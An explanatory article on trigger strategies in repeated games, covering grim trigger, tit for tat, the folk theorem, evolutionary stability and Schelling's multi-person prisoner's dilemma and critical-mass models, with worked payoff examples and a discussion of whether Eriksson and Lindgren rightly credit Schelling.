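# Schelling's trigger strategies in repeated games and evolutionary models of cooperation

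## Repeated dilemmas and the strategy of permanent retaliation

In a game that the same players play many times, a player using a trigger strategy cooperates until the others' cooperation falls below a set level, then defects. Economists use such strategies to explain how people and firms keep bargains that no court enforces. Biologists and modellers of social evolution also use the term, but they study which strategies would spread through a population if the more successful ones gained followers or offspring.

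The evolutionary literature often credits the idea to Thomas Schelling, the American economist who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics with the mathematician Robert Aumann. *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma* (Eriksson and Lindgren, 2005) models groups in which selection acts on a small set of behaviours, "trigger strategies (Schelling, 1978)". Schelling's book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* was published in 1978, but he had already remarked in 1956 that the prospect of future dealings holds many agreements together. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) pairs that remark with the theory of repeated games, which later supplied the proof. The proof is easiest to follow in the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

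### The dilemma, once and repeated

Each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose. If both cooperate, each receives a reward R. If both defect, each receives the lower payoff P. If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0.25 and S = 0, the payoffs look like this:

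| Your choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 1 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 1.5 | P = 0.25 |

Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 1.5 instead of 1 if the other cooperates and 0.25 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 0.25 each, when both could have had 1 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their choice alone.

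Modellers usually also require R to be greater than the average of T and S. Without this condition, two players could do better than they would by always cooperating if they took turns exploiting each other. Here the average is 0.75, so the condition holds.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation are usually credited with discovering the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that in early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The players did not settle into constant defection. Flood and Dresher showed a draft of their report to John Nash, who replied that a hundred rounds make one large game, in which a player can react to earlier rounds. He also described the strategy of permanent retaliation and noted that it is an equilibrium if the game has no fixed end.

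In a single round a player chooses only a move, but in a repeated game the player chooses a strategy, a rule that fixes a move for every history the player might face. Even in a game of five rounds, a player can face 31 different records of the other player's past moves (one before the first round, two before the second, and so on up to sixteen before the fifth). With two possible moves for each record, there are 2³¹ strategies. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, gives the total as over two billion. Nobody can compare them all, which is one reason theorists work with small families of simple rules.

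A known last round prevents cooperation, at least among players who reason perfectly and know that the others do too. Suppose the game lasts exactly M rounds. In round M, cooperating can't bring any future benefit, so both players defect. In round M − 1, both know they will defect in the next round whatever they do now, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Most models therefore replace the fixed ending with a continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that there will be another. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which is two if δ is 0.5 and ten if δ is 0.9. δ has to stay constant, or at least not fall too far. If the players know that the game will stop at some uncertain point before round 1,000, they can start the backward reasoning at round 999. With a constant δ, players face the same chances of future play in every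 round.

Economists often read δ as a discount factor, the weight a player gives to next year's income compared with this year's. The algebra is the same under either reading. "Patient players" in economists' theorems and "a high chance of meeting again" in biology both mean that δ is close to one.

### Grim trigger

Grim trigger is the harshest trigger strategy for two players. A player using it cooperates from the first round until either player defects, then defects in every later round.

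Suppose both players use it. Each earns R in every round, and the expected total is R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − δ). Now let one of them defect. The deviator collects T once. The other player defects in all later rounds, the deviator can do no better than defect too, and so each remaining round brings P. The deviator's total is T + δP/(1 − δ). Defection therefore does not pay as long as

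R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Rearranging the same inequality gives T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ). The left side is the one-off gain from cheating, and the right side is the cheater's loss in each later round multiplied by the expected number of later rounds.

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. A game with δ = 0.4 lasts fewer than two rounds on average, yet the threat of retaliation is already enough to sustain cooperation. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation brings 10 and defection only 3.75, but at δ = 0.2, cooperation brings 1.25 and defection 1.56.

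Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, works through the case with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 and finds a threshold of one half, as the formula predicts. The set of equilibria can change abruptly at the threshold. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which constant defection is the only equilibrium for any δ below one half, but many others exist as soon as δ reaches one half.

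A player can always guarantee at least P per round by defecting, so no opponent can hold a cheat below that, and grim trigger holds the cheat to exactly P. If grim trigger cannot sustain constant cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, no other strategy can.

### Tit for tat

A player using tit for tat, a milder strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The strategy became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. Tit for tat won, and then won a second tournament whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first. Its reputation has since declined. In the closest replication of Axelrod's design, held for the twentieth anniversary of his book, it came fourteenth out of fifty.

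Its mildness opens a second way to cheat. Against grim trigger a player who defects once has nothing left to gain from good behaviour. Against tit for tat the same player can defect, cooperate in the next round while the other retaliates, and so restore peace. The two rounds bring T + δS, where steady cooperation would have brought R + δR. To deter this, tit for tat needs

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

in addition to the condition for grim trigger, which still rules out defecting for good. With the running payoffs the new threshold is 0.5/1 = 0.5. In a game with δ = 0.45, then, grim trigger sustains cooperation and tit for tat does not: cheating and making amends yields 1.5 over the two rounds, against 1.45 for cooperating throughout.

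The gap between the two thresholds depends on the payoffs and is zero when T + S = R + P. This holds in a simple exchange of goods, where you lose the same amount by handing something over whether or not the other side delivers.

### Whether the threat is credible

Permanent retaliation also hurts the player who retaliates. After a single defection, a player using grim trigger gives up any chance of earning the mutual-cooperation payoff, R, again and accepts the lower mutual-defection payoff, P. A player tempted to defect might therefore doubt that anyone would carry out the threat.

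Game theorists test such threats with subgame perfection, a concept the German economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies remain best replies to each other after every history, including histories that never occur when everyone follows them. Grim trigger is subgame perfect if the condition on δ holds. If nobody has defected, cooperating is best by the calculation above. If somebody has, both strategies call for permanent defection, and the best reply to a player who will always defect is to always defect. The punishment needs no outside enforcement because permanent mutual defection is itself an equilibrium.

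The grim trigger rule has to count a player's own defections as well as the other's, as Rasmusen points out. Otherwise, a player who had just defected by mistake would have to cooperate in the next round while the other retaliated, and would earn S when P was available. Ray calls the version that counts every defection "modified" grim trigger and proves subgame perfection for that version.

Tit for tat generally fails the test. Suppose your partner defects once and you both then follow the rule. You defect while your partner cooperates, then the roles swap, and the alternation never ends. You would do better to ignore the defection and go back to earning R whenever δ is greater than (T − R)/(R − S), which is 0.5 in the example. But δ must be at least that high for tit for tat to deter the first defection, so in the example the rule both deters a defection and leaves you willing to punish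 it only if δ is exactly 0.5.

Subgame perfection does not answer one objection to grim trigger. Once punishment has begun, both players would be better off if they agreed to end it and cooperate again. If they can talk and expect to forgive each other, the threat of punishment no longer deters defection. The usual defence is that each player's retaliation is a best reply to the other's. This is true, but it does not explain why two people who could agree to cooperate at the outset could not do so a second time.

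### Friedman's theorem and the folk theorem

The economist James Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, applied this reasoning beyond the prisoner's dilemma to infinitely repeated games in general, which he called supergames. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, the players can keep to the preferred outcome until someone departs from it, then play the one-shot equilibrium for ever. If δ is close enough to one, nobody gains by departing. Friedman claimed only that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin observe that they are also subgame perfect, as grim trigger is, because repeating a one-shot equilibrium for ever is always an equilibrium.

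Permanent retaliation is not always the most effective threat outside the prisoner's dilemma. Ray gives an example, due to the economist Dilip Abreu, of two firms that can each produce a low, medium or high quantity. If both produce low output, each earns 10. Medium output by both is the one-shot equilibrium and earns each firm 7. A firm that cheats on the low-output arrangement earns 15 for one round. Reverting to medium output forever deters cheating only if δ is at least 5/8. A single round of high output, a price war that costs each firm 15, followed by a return to cooperation, deters cheating for δ as low as 3/5. The price war is the more effective threat because the one-shot equilibrium still leaves a cheat with 7 a round, well above the worst that a rival could inflict.

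The folk theorem describes which payoffs players can sustain when they may choose their threats freely. It got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone could say who had proved it first. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player anticipates their actions and responds as well as possible. If δ is close enough to one, every feasible combination of average payoffs in which each player gets more than their minimax payoff can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game.

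In the simplest proof of the folk theorem, the other players hold any deviator to the minimax payoff forever. They may not want to do this, since it can hurt them more than it hurts the deviator. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the theorem also holds for subgame perfect equilibria, in which players must be willing to carry out their threats. It always holds with two players, and it holds with more players under a mild condition that lets the group reward those who carry out a punishment.

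In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax payoff is P, here 0.25, and the theorem allows some strange equilibria. Suppose that you cooperate in every round while your partner defects in every second one. You average 0.5 and your partner 1.25. Both averages are above 0.25, so if δ is high enough the two of you can sustain this pattern by threatening to defect for ever after any departure from it. The pattern could still be an equilibrium if your partner defected in 70 per cent of rounds, leaving you with an average of 0.3.

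The theorem's drawback is that it allows too much. It shows that cooperation among self-interested players is possible, but so are constant defection and nearly everything in between. Ray warns that economists have no "right" to assume that players will find the best equilibrium. In one of his examples, firms can get stuck charging more than a monopolist would, which lowers their own profits. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, proved that subgame perfection rules out virtually no observable behaviour over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. For example, ten years of watching two firms undercut each other only in odd-numbered months would not refute the theory.

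### From players to populations

Evolutionary game theory studies the same games without assuming that players reason about the future. Each member of a population has a strategy that it inherited or copied. Members meet at random and play, and strategies that earn more become more common. The aim is to find which strategies persist under selection, rather than which one a rational player would choose.

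A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once it is common. In a population where nearly everyone uses strategy A, a newcomer with strategy B mostly meets A, so A resists B if A earns more against A than B does. If they tie, A must earn more against B than B earns against itself. This condition is stricter than Nash equilibrium, which requires only that B earn no more against A than A does.

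The second tool is replicator dynamics, the rule that a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Eriksson and Lindgren use a version that moves in generations. If x is a strategy's share, f its average payoff, f̄ the average payoff of the whole population and ε the fraction of the population replaced in each generation, the next share is

x′ = x + ε(f/f̄ − 1)x.

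They set ε at 0.1, and any small value gives the same dynamics at a different speed.

Both tools are easy to try on the running example. With δ = 0.9, the expected totals for the strategy on the left when it meets the strategy at the top are these:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Grim trigger | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 10 | 2.25 |
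| Unconditional defector | 15 | 3.75 | 2.5 |

Suppose the population contains only defectors and users of grim trigger, with no unconditional cooperators. A rare user of grim trigger among defectors earns 2.25 while the defectors earn 2.5, so grim trigger dies out. A rare defector among users of grim trigger earns 3.75 while the others earn 10, so defection dies out. Each strategy is therefore stable against the other, and the starting mixture decides which one takes over. The two average payoffs are equal when grim trigger has a share of 1/26, or just under 4 per cent, and above this tipping point grim trigger spreads. Starting from 10 per cent, its share rises to about 10.14 per cent after one generation and keeps growing. If δ is only 0.5, the tipping point rises to one half, so cooperation can persist once it is common but needs a much larger initial share to spread.

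Unconditional cooperators also earn 10 among users of grim trigger, because nobody defects and the two rules produce the same behaviour. Selection therefore favours neither rule, so grim trigger is not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, and the share of unconditional cooperators can drift upwards by chance. Once they pass five-ninths of the population, a rare defector earns more than the cooperators around it and begins to spread. The folk theorem does not capture this slow drift, because a tie does not disturb a Nash equilibrium.

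### Two meanings of "trigger strategy"

The term "trigger strategy" means different things in the two literatures. In economics it is a rule that punishes any departure from an agreed pattern of play, and it is interesting because the fear of retaliation keeps everyone to that pattern. Grim trigger and Friedman's strategies are of this kind, and the main questions about them are how large δ must be and whether the threat is credible.

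The biologists' trigger strategies form a family for groups of n players. A player with strategy s_k cooperates as long as at least k of the others do. The threshold k runs from 0, the unconditional cooperator, to n, the unconditional defector, who requires more cooperating partners than the group contains. The strategies differ in how much defection they tolerate, and selection acts on that variation. The retaliation need not serve to deter anyone. In a pair, s_1 is nearly the same as grim trigger, because it stops cooperating when its only partner does. In a group of ten, the biologists' strategies can differ widely from grim trigger. A rule that ends cooperation after a single defection corresponds to s_9, whereas a player with s_3 will keep cooperating alongside six defectors.

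## What Schelling wrote about thresholds and threats

Schelling worked out most of his ideas about cooperation in groups in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973), a journal article that he published five years before *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* and reworked as chapter 7 of that book. The article begins with Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, who had suffered a brain injury from a blow with a hockey stick. *Newsweek* reported afterwards that most players still went without helmets. One admitted that this was foolish, but said he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

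The article deals with either-or choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. Schelling's examples include getting vaccinated, carrying a gun and keeping to a whaling limit. To simplify the problem, he assumes that everyone has the same payoffs and that only the number of people making each choice matters, not who they are.

### A prisoner's dilemma for many players

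In the two-player prisoner's dilemma it is clear what "the other player" does. In a group, some of the others may cooperate while the rest defect, so the definition has to cover the cases in between. Schelling proposes four conditions for what he calls a uniform multi-person prisoner's dilemma:

1. There are n people, who all have the same two choices and the same payoffs.
2. Each person does better by defecting, whatever the others do.
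3. Whichever choice a person makes, that person does better the more of the others cooperate.
4. There is a number greater than one such that, if at least that many people cooperate and the rest defect, the cooperators do better than if everyone had defected. If fewer cooperate, they do not.

The number in the fourth condition is the size of the smallest coalition whose members can gain by cooperating even if no one else does. Schelling calls such a coalition "viable" and writes the minimum size as k. This report uses k* instead, because k denotes the trigger level in a player's strategy.

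Schelling draws the situation as two curves above a horizontal axis that counts how many of the others cooperate. The upper curve gives the payoff for defecting and the lower curve the payoff for cooperating. Both rise to the right, because everyone benefits when others cooperate, and they never cross, because defecting always pays better. The right-hand end of the lower curve is higher than the left-hand end of the upper one, so universal cooperation pays more than universal defection. The size k* is where the lower curve reaches the height of the upper curve's left-hand end.

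The payoffs from the two-player example extend easily to a group of ten. Following Eriksson and Lindgren, let each member make one choice that counts against all nine others, and let the payoff be the average over those nine pairings. With T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0.25 and S = 0, some points on the two curves are:

| Others who cooperate | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating | 0 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1 |
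| Payoff for defecting | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.5 |

If three people cooperate, each has two cooperating partners and earns 0.22, which is less than the 0.25 that everyone gets when all defect. If four cooperate, each earns 0.33, so k* is 4. The six people who stay out earn 0.81 each, more than twice as much as the cooperators. Schelling expects the members of a small coalition to resent the free riders, but they still gain by belonging to it.

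Schelling's four conditions do not require the group's total payoff to be highest when everyone cooperates. He gave the example of smallpox vaccination. The vaccine harmed a few people, and its protection of the community levelled off before everyone was vaccinated, so it was probably best not to vaccinate the whole population. Someone then has to decide who may go unvaccinated. The problem is worse if the total is highest with fewer than k* cooperators, because those cooperators would be better off if everyone defected, unless the others compensated them. Eriksson and Lindgren rule out such cases by assuming that the total rises whenever one more player cooperates.

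### Whales, lighthouses and a crowded harbour

Schelling also finds that the effect of group size on k* depends on what people are cooperating over. In whaling, if enough vessels ignore the limit, the remaining captains gain nothing by holding back, however many of them there are.

A lighthouse is different because free riders can use its light without taking anything away from the people who paid for it. Suppose it costs 100 to build and is worth 6 to each shipowner who can see it. If seventeen owners share the cost, each pays a little under 6 and comes out ahead, whether the fleet has twenty ships or two thousand.

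k* can even grow faster than the group. In Schelling's harbour, traffic clogs up when more than 40 vessels operate at once, and owners can agree to operate only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 have to join, because their 30 vessels and the free riders' 10 make exactly 40. With 120 owners, all 120 have to join, so 20 extra owners raise k* by 30.

In the group of ten, a cooperator comes out ahead only if more than a quarter of the others cooperate, so k* is 4. With the same four payoff numbers, k* would be 26 in a group of a hundred. As the group grows, k* rises, but its share of the group falls towards a quarter.

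The temptation to stay out can also grow or shrink as more people join. A captain who ignores the whaling limit catches more whales when more of the others observe it, while each new contributor to the lighthouse lowers the cost for the next one. The group of ten resembles the whalers because the gain from defecting rises from 0.25 when nobody else cooperates to 0.5 when everybody else does.

### When a coalition is too large

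Schelling considers a group in which some members have bound themselves to cooperate whatever happens. He asks whether the others are still in a multi-person prisoner's dilemma, that is, whether they could still gain by forming their own coalition.

In the group of ten, a first coalition of four leaves six outsiders who earn 0.81 each. If all six joined, everyone would earn 1. If only five joined, those five would still gain, earning 0.89 each. A first coalition of five leaves five outsiders who earn 0.94 each and can improve on that only if all of them join. With a first coalition of six, the four outsiders earn 1.08 each, more than they would under universal cooperation, so they have no reason to join, separately or together.

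A coalition can thus be "too large", in Schelling's phrase. It has to reach k* to be worth forming, but if it grows far beyond k*, it gives away so much that outsiders no longer want a bargain. In the example, the whole group of ten also loses, earning 7.67 in total when it could have earned 10.

The outsiders can defect without worry only because the coalition has committed itself to cooperating. Schelling remarks in passing that its members could coerce the others by threatening to disband and defect. If the six did so, the outsiders' payoff would fall from 1.08 to 0.25, so they would do better to join and earn 1. This is the closest the article comes to a trigger strategy for a group, since the coalition's cooperation would depend on how many others cooperate. Schelling does not say how the members would make the threat believable. Disbanding would cut their own payoff from 0.56 to 0.25,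 although each member individually would rather defect anyway.

He turns to groups with some organisation, such as unions or clubs that can decide for their members. If the ten people belong to two such blocs of five, and each bloc makes a single choice, the dilemma disappears because each bloc does better by cooperating whatever the other does. When the other bloc cooperates, a bloc earns 1 per member by cooperating and 0.94 by defecting. When the other bloc defects, it earns 0.44 by cooperating and 0.25 by defecting. With other curves, two equal blocs might each want to match the other's choice or to do the opposite, or they might face an ordinary two-player prisoner's dilemma. Which of these games people are in depends on both the payoff curves and who makes the decisions.

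### Critical mass

Chapter 3 of the book covers activities that keep themselves going once enough people take part. Schelling calls his models of them critical-mass models, after the amount of fissile material that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, a survey of the field, lists his examples, including faculty seminars, informal volleyball games, applause, bank runs and pedestrians who cross against the lights. People differ in their thresholds, the number or share of other participants that makes taking part worthwhile for them.

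These situations are not prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player would rather defect however many others cooperate. Someone who likes volleyball wants to play once enough others turn up. A threshold in a critical-mass model therefore follows directly from a person's preferences, while a player in a dilemma who cooperates only if others do needs a further reason to keep to that rule.

Schelling's main finding was that the same group can have several equilibria. Suppose ten people have thresholds from 0 to 9, one at each number. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 follows, and so on until all ten take part. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person still starts, but nobody else will join just one participant, so the activity stops there. If all ten were already taking part, though, they would all continue, since each would see nine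 others. An observer who saw only the lone participant might conclude that the others had no interest, even though a very small change in one person's threshold would lead everyone to join.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this sensitivity to small differences the central theme of *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He was thinking of riots, which start with nobody taking part, so he asked where a group would end up from there. Schelling described the distribution of thresholds with a smooth curve and looked for every point at which the group could settle. In the altered group of ten, Schelling's method gives both such points, one participant and ten, while Granovetter's gives only the first. With trigger strategies, by contrast, everyone except the unconditional defectors cooperates in the first round, and cooperation can only hold steady or fall after that.

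According to the same survey, Timur Kuran applied the model to the Iranian revolution of 1979, Peter Hedström applied it to the spread of Swedish trade unions between 1890 and 1940, and the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf formalized it statistically.

In his 1973 article, Schelling connects critical mass to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoff for cooperating starts lower than the payoff for defecting but rises more steeply as more people cooperate, so the two curves cross. If the group is large enough to reach the crossing, it has two equilibria, one with everybody defecting and one with everybody cooperating. If the group is smaller, the curves stop before they meet, and its members are in a multi-person prisoner's dilemma. Schelling calls this dilemma a "truncated dual equilibrium" because the group has too few people to reach the crossing. Group size matters in this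 way only if payoffs depend on the number of cooperators rather than their proportion.

Where proportions matter, dividing the population can instead help a habit survive. *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* gives smoking and wearing turtlenecks as examples of habits that people adopt when enough of those around them have done so. Suppose a habit survives wherever at least 30 per cent of people have it, and 15 people in a population of 100 do. If they are spread evenly, they are too few to sustain it. If all 15 share a workplace of 40, they make up 37.5 per cent of it, and the habit can last there.

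### Making choices conditional

By the middle of the article, Schelling concludes that the prisoner's dilemma is less special in large groups than in pairs. He thinks it matters more whether the better outcome enforces itself once people reach it or gives each person a reason to abandon it. Driving on the right is an example of the first kind. When everybody does it, nobody wants to drive on the left, so the only difficulty is getting everybody to switch. Problems of the second kind, he writes, require coercion, enforceable contracts, central decisions or "some way to make everybody's choice conditional on everybody else's".

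A population of trigger strategies is one such way, but Schelling does not build a mechanism of that kind in the article. In the book, he describes the attitude behind it more fully when he discusses saving water. He argues that people need an enforceable social contract: "I'll cooperate if you and everybody else will". A feeling of solidarity may be enough in an emergency, but it is less reliable when the sacrifice is a long-drawn-out nuisance, when people share nothing except their water pipes, and when each suspects that many others are cheating. Most people will then cooperate half-heartedly, and some not at all.

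A little later Schelling considers people who are willing to do their part as long as everybody else does. He suggests that they may have a "limited tolerance" for evidence, or even suspicion, that others are cheating. Such people resemble players with a trigger level, which can be in the middle of the range because people with limited tolerance will put up with some cheating before they stop. Schelling does not say how much cheating they will accept, how they find out about it, or whether their reaction makes anyone else behave better.

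### Threats, promises and commitment

Much earlier, in his work on bargaining and nuclear deterrence, Schelling had studied how one person's conditional behaviour influences another. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) collects much of this work. He uses "threat" narrowly, to mean saying that you will respond to an unwelcome act in a way that you would rather avoid when the time comes. A promise has the same structure, except that the response you would rather avoid is a reward. The other side has reason to doubt both. Once a threat has failed, for example, you would rather not carry it out, because doing so would hurt you.

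Schelling argued that a threat can be made credible through commitment, a step taken beforehand that makes it damaging or impossible to back down. A general can burn the bridges behind an army, and a negotiator can stake a reputation on not giving way. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* gives the example of a firm that invests in capacity it does not need yet. Rivals can see that the firm is equipped for a price war, so they are less likely to enter its market. The firm gains by limiting its own later choices. Schelling's Harvard colleague Richard Zeckhauser points out that Schelling had clear concepts of threats, promises and commitments long before economists had formal tools, such as perfect equilibrium, for testing whether a threat is credible.

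His distinction shows that the promise to return cooperation is the part of a trigger strategy that is hard to believe. If two people play the prisoner's dilemma once and you move second, you might announce that you will do whatever the other player does. If they defect, you will want to defect too, because that brings you 0.25 instead of 0, so this half of the announcement needs no commitment. If they cooperate, you will be tempted to defect and get 1.5 instead of 1, so your promise to cooperate does need a commitment.

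In a repeated game, future rounds can replace that commitment, since a player who breaks the promise loses the other's cooperation from then on. When both players use grim trigger, neither makes a threat in Schelling's strict sense, because punishing a defection is each player's best reply.

Schelling saw that repetition could sustain cooperation, and he showed how to create repetition where it did not exist. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956), later chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, considers two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to cheat if the other pays first, so neither wants to begin. They can solve this by dividing the gift into many small payments made in turn. Neither then risks more than one instalment at a time, and either can stop as soon as the other does. The plan "pay the next instalment as long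 as the other has paid the last one" is a two-player trigger strategy, though Schelling does not call it that.

Schelling's argument was informal, and the theory of repeated games exposes a gap in it. If both people know which instalment is the last, the backward reasoning that undermines cooperation in games of fixed length applies to instalments as well. Small instalments do not remove this problem, but they reduce the risk in each act of trust, which may be enough for people who do not carry the reasoning all the way back to the first instalment.

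*The Strategy of Conflict* also describes a threshold that works as a deterrent. Schelling recalls that soon after the first atomic explosion, some journalists speculated that a chain reaction would destroy the atmosphere after a certain number of nuclear explosions. Someone suggested that if the number was n, governments should openly set off n − 1 bombs. Anyone who used another would then destroy everyone, including themselves, so the scheme requires no commitment to retaliate. Similarly, in a group whose members all stop cooperating after a single defection, any member can end cooperation with one act, but there the other members have to carry out the punishment.

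In 1978, the year *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* came out, Schelling returned to conditional behaviour in a two-page paper in the *American Economic Review*, "Altruism, Meanness, and Other Potentially Strategic Behaviors". It discusses how someone might gain from being disposed to help or hurt other people. When Schelling won the Nobel prize in 2005, an admirer posted the paper's ending on an internet message board under the heading "I hurt anyone who fails to help anyone who helps me". A person with that disposition reacts to how others treat third parties, which a trigger strategy cannot do because it responds only to the number of cooperators. The disposition is also a threat in the narrow sense whenever hurting people leaves that person worse off. It therefore works only if other people believe in it, so a reputation for meanness might be worth having. Biologists and economists later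 studied whether evolution could produce such dispositions.

### Did Schelling describe trigger strategies?

Eriksson and Lindgren attribute the whole set of trigger levels to Schelling, citing his 1978 book without a page number. This attribution is only partly justified. They repeat it in a second paper, on the effect of finite population size.

The word "trigger" does not occur in the 1973 article or in the passages of the book that come closest to the idea, on the social contract and on people's limited tolerance of cheating. The article does mention repeated choices, and Schelling notes that people can adjust easily when they can see what others are doing and lose nothing by switching. But he never defines a rule that tells a player what to do in each round or adds up payoffs over time. At the end he says that all his equilibria are only "potential" ones, because he has left out the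 order and timing of choices, whether people can reverse them, and what they know about each other. His group model is therefore static. It shows where a group could settle, but doesn't specify the strategies that would lead there.

The confusion is easy to understand, because three different numbers can each go by the name of threshold:

| Number | What it tells you | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
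| Viable coalition size k* | How many people must cooperate to do better than if everyone defected | The payoffs of the game |
| A person's threshold in a critical-mass model | How many others must take part before this person wants to | That person's own preferences |
| Trigger level k | How many others must cooperate for this player to go on cooperating | The player's strategy, which selection can change |

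Schelling supplied the first two. The third comes from the evolutionary models of Boyd and Richerson (1988) and Molander (1992), and the later ones of Eriksson and Lindgren. These models also specify who moves when, what happens in the first round, and how each player's payoff affects the next generation, which Schelling left open.

The citation fits better if the model is read as a single-round game that follows a negotiation. Eriksson and Lindgren assume that the game goes on indefinitely and count only the average payoff per round, so the early rounds in which the players adjust to each other do not affect the result. They point out that the same model could describe a game of one round in which the players first negotiate binding contracts. Each player would then sign up to cooperate on condition that at least k others did. This is very close to Schelling's coalition, whose members may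 join through an enforceable contract, and to his call for a way of making each choice depend on everyone else's. However, he did not give the members different conditions for signing, or ask which conditions would survive if the more successful signatories gained followers.

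## Trigger levels in a group and how the group settles

Eriksson and Lindgren specify a rule for each player and a procedure for working out where a group of such players ends up, both of which Schelling left open. As before, a player with strategy s_k cooperates as long as at least k of the others do, so in a group of n players s_0 always cooperates and s_n never does.

The payoffs are those of the group of ten above, written for any n. If j of the others cooperate, a player earns

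V(C|j) = j/(n − 1) by cooperating, and

V(D|j) = (Tj + P(n − 1 − j))/(n − 1) by defecting.

Each formula averages the payoffs from n − 1 two-player games, with R set to 1 and S to 0. Boyd and Richerson's earlier model used the same payoffs with T − P fixed at 1. Molander's model allowed payoff curves of other shapes.

Eriksson and Lindgren also want the group's total payoff to rise whenever a defector switches to cooperating, but their formulas don't guarantee this. When one player starts to cooperate in a group of defectors, the total changes by T − 2P, which is negative if P is more than half of T, as it is in some of the cases they simulate. The requirement is met when T = 1.5 and P = 0.25, and how a group settles does not depend on it.

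### Leaving, round by round

In the first round everyone cooperates except the unconditional defectors. Each cooperator then counts the other cooperators, and anyone who finds fewer than their trigger level switches to defecting. This lowers the count for those who remain, so more of them may switch after the next round. The process ends when nobody else switches, which happens by round n.

Players who stop cooperating never start again. The rule depends only on the previous round and would let them resume if they saw more cooperators than when they stopped, but the number of cooperators can't rise until one of them resumes.

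In a pair, s_1 can be read as either grim trigger or tit for tat, because the two rules differ only against a partner who defects and later cooperates again, and no strategy in this family does that. *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012) uses the same rule for groups and calls it a generalisation of tit for tat, treating the pair as the case with two players and a threshold of one.

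Cooperation can start to break down only if the group contains an unconditional defector. Without one, every player sees n − 1 others cooperate in the first round, which is enough to keep even s_{n−1} cooperating.

Take five players with trigger levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The last is the unconditional defector.

| Round | Levels still cooperating | Other cooperators each one sees | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
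|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.1875 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| 5 | none | | | 0.25 |

In each round, the strictest player still cooperating is one cooperator short and stops, which leaves the next strictest one short. The tolerant players do worst during this decline. Over the first four rounds, the player with level 4 earns 3.375 and the player with level 1 earns 1.5. That difference would matter a great deal in a short game, but in the endless game of Eriksson and Lindgren all five players average 0.25 per round.

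If a second player at level 2 replaces the player at level 3, the levels are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. The player at level 4 stops cooperating after the first round, as before. Each of the three remaining cooperators sees two others cooperating, which is enough for all of them. From then on, the cooperators earn 0.5 each and the two defectors earn 1.1875 each.

The player at level 4 behaves identically in the two groups but gets very different payoffs. A level 3 player in that position would have tolerated the one defector, and four players would have kept cooperating for 0.75 each. In the second group, the level 4 player does better by no longer cooperating, earning 1.1875, because the others continue to cooperate. In the first group, the others stop cooperating too, and the player ends up with 0.25.

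### Finding the end point without the rounds

An appendix to the 2005 paper gives a rule that skips the rounds. If i players are cooperating, each sees i − 1 others, so all of them must have trigger levels below i. The group settles at the largest i for which at least i players have levels below i. For the two groups of five the count goes like this:

| i | Players with a level below i: levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Players with a level below i: levels 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 |
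|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first group the count is always one short, so i is 0. In the second it reaches 3 at i = 3.

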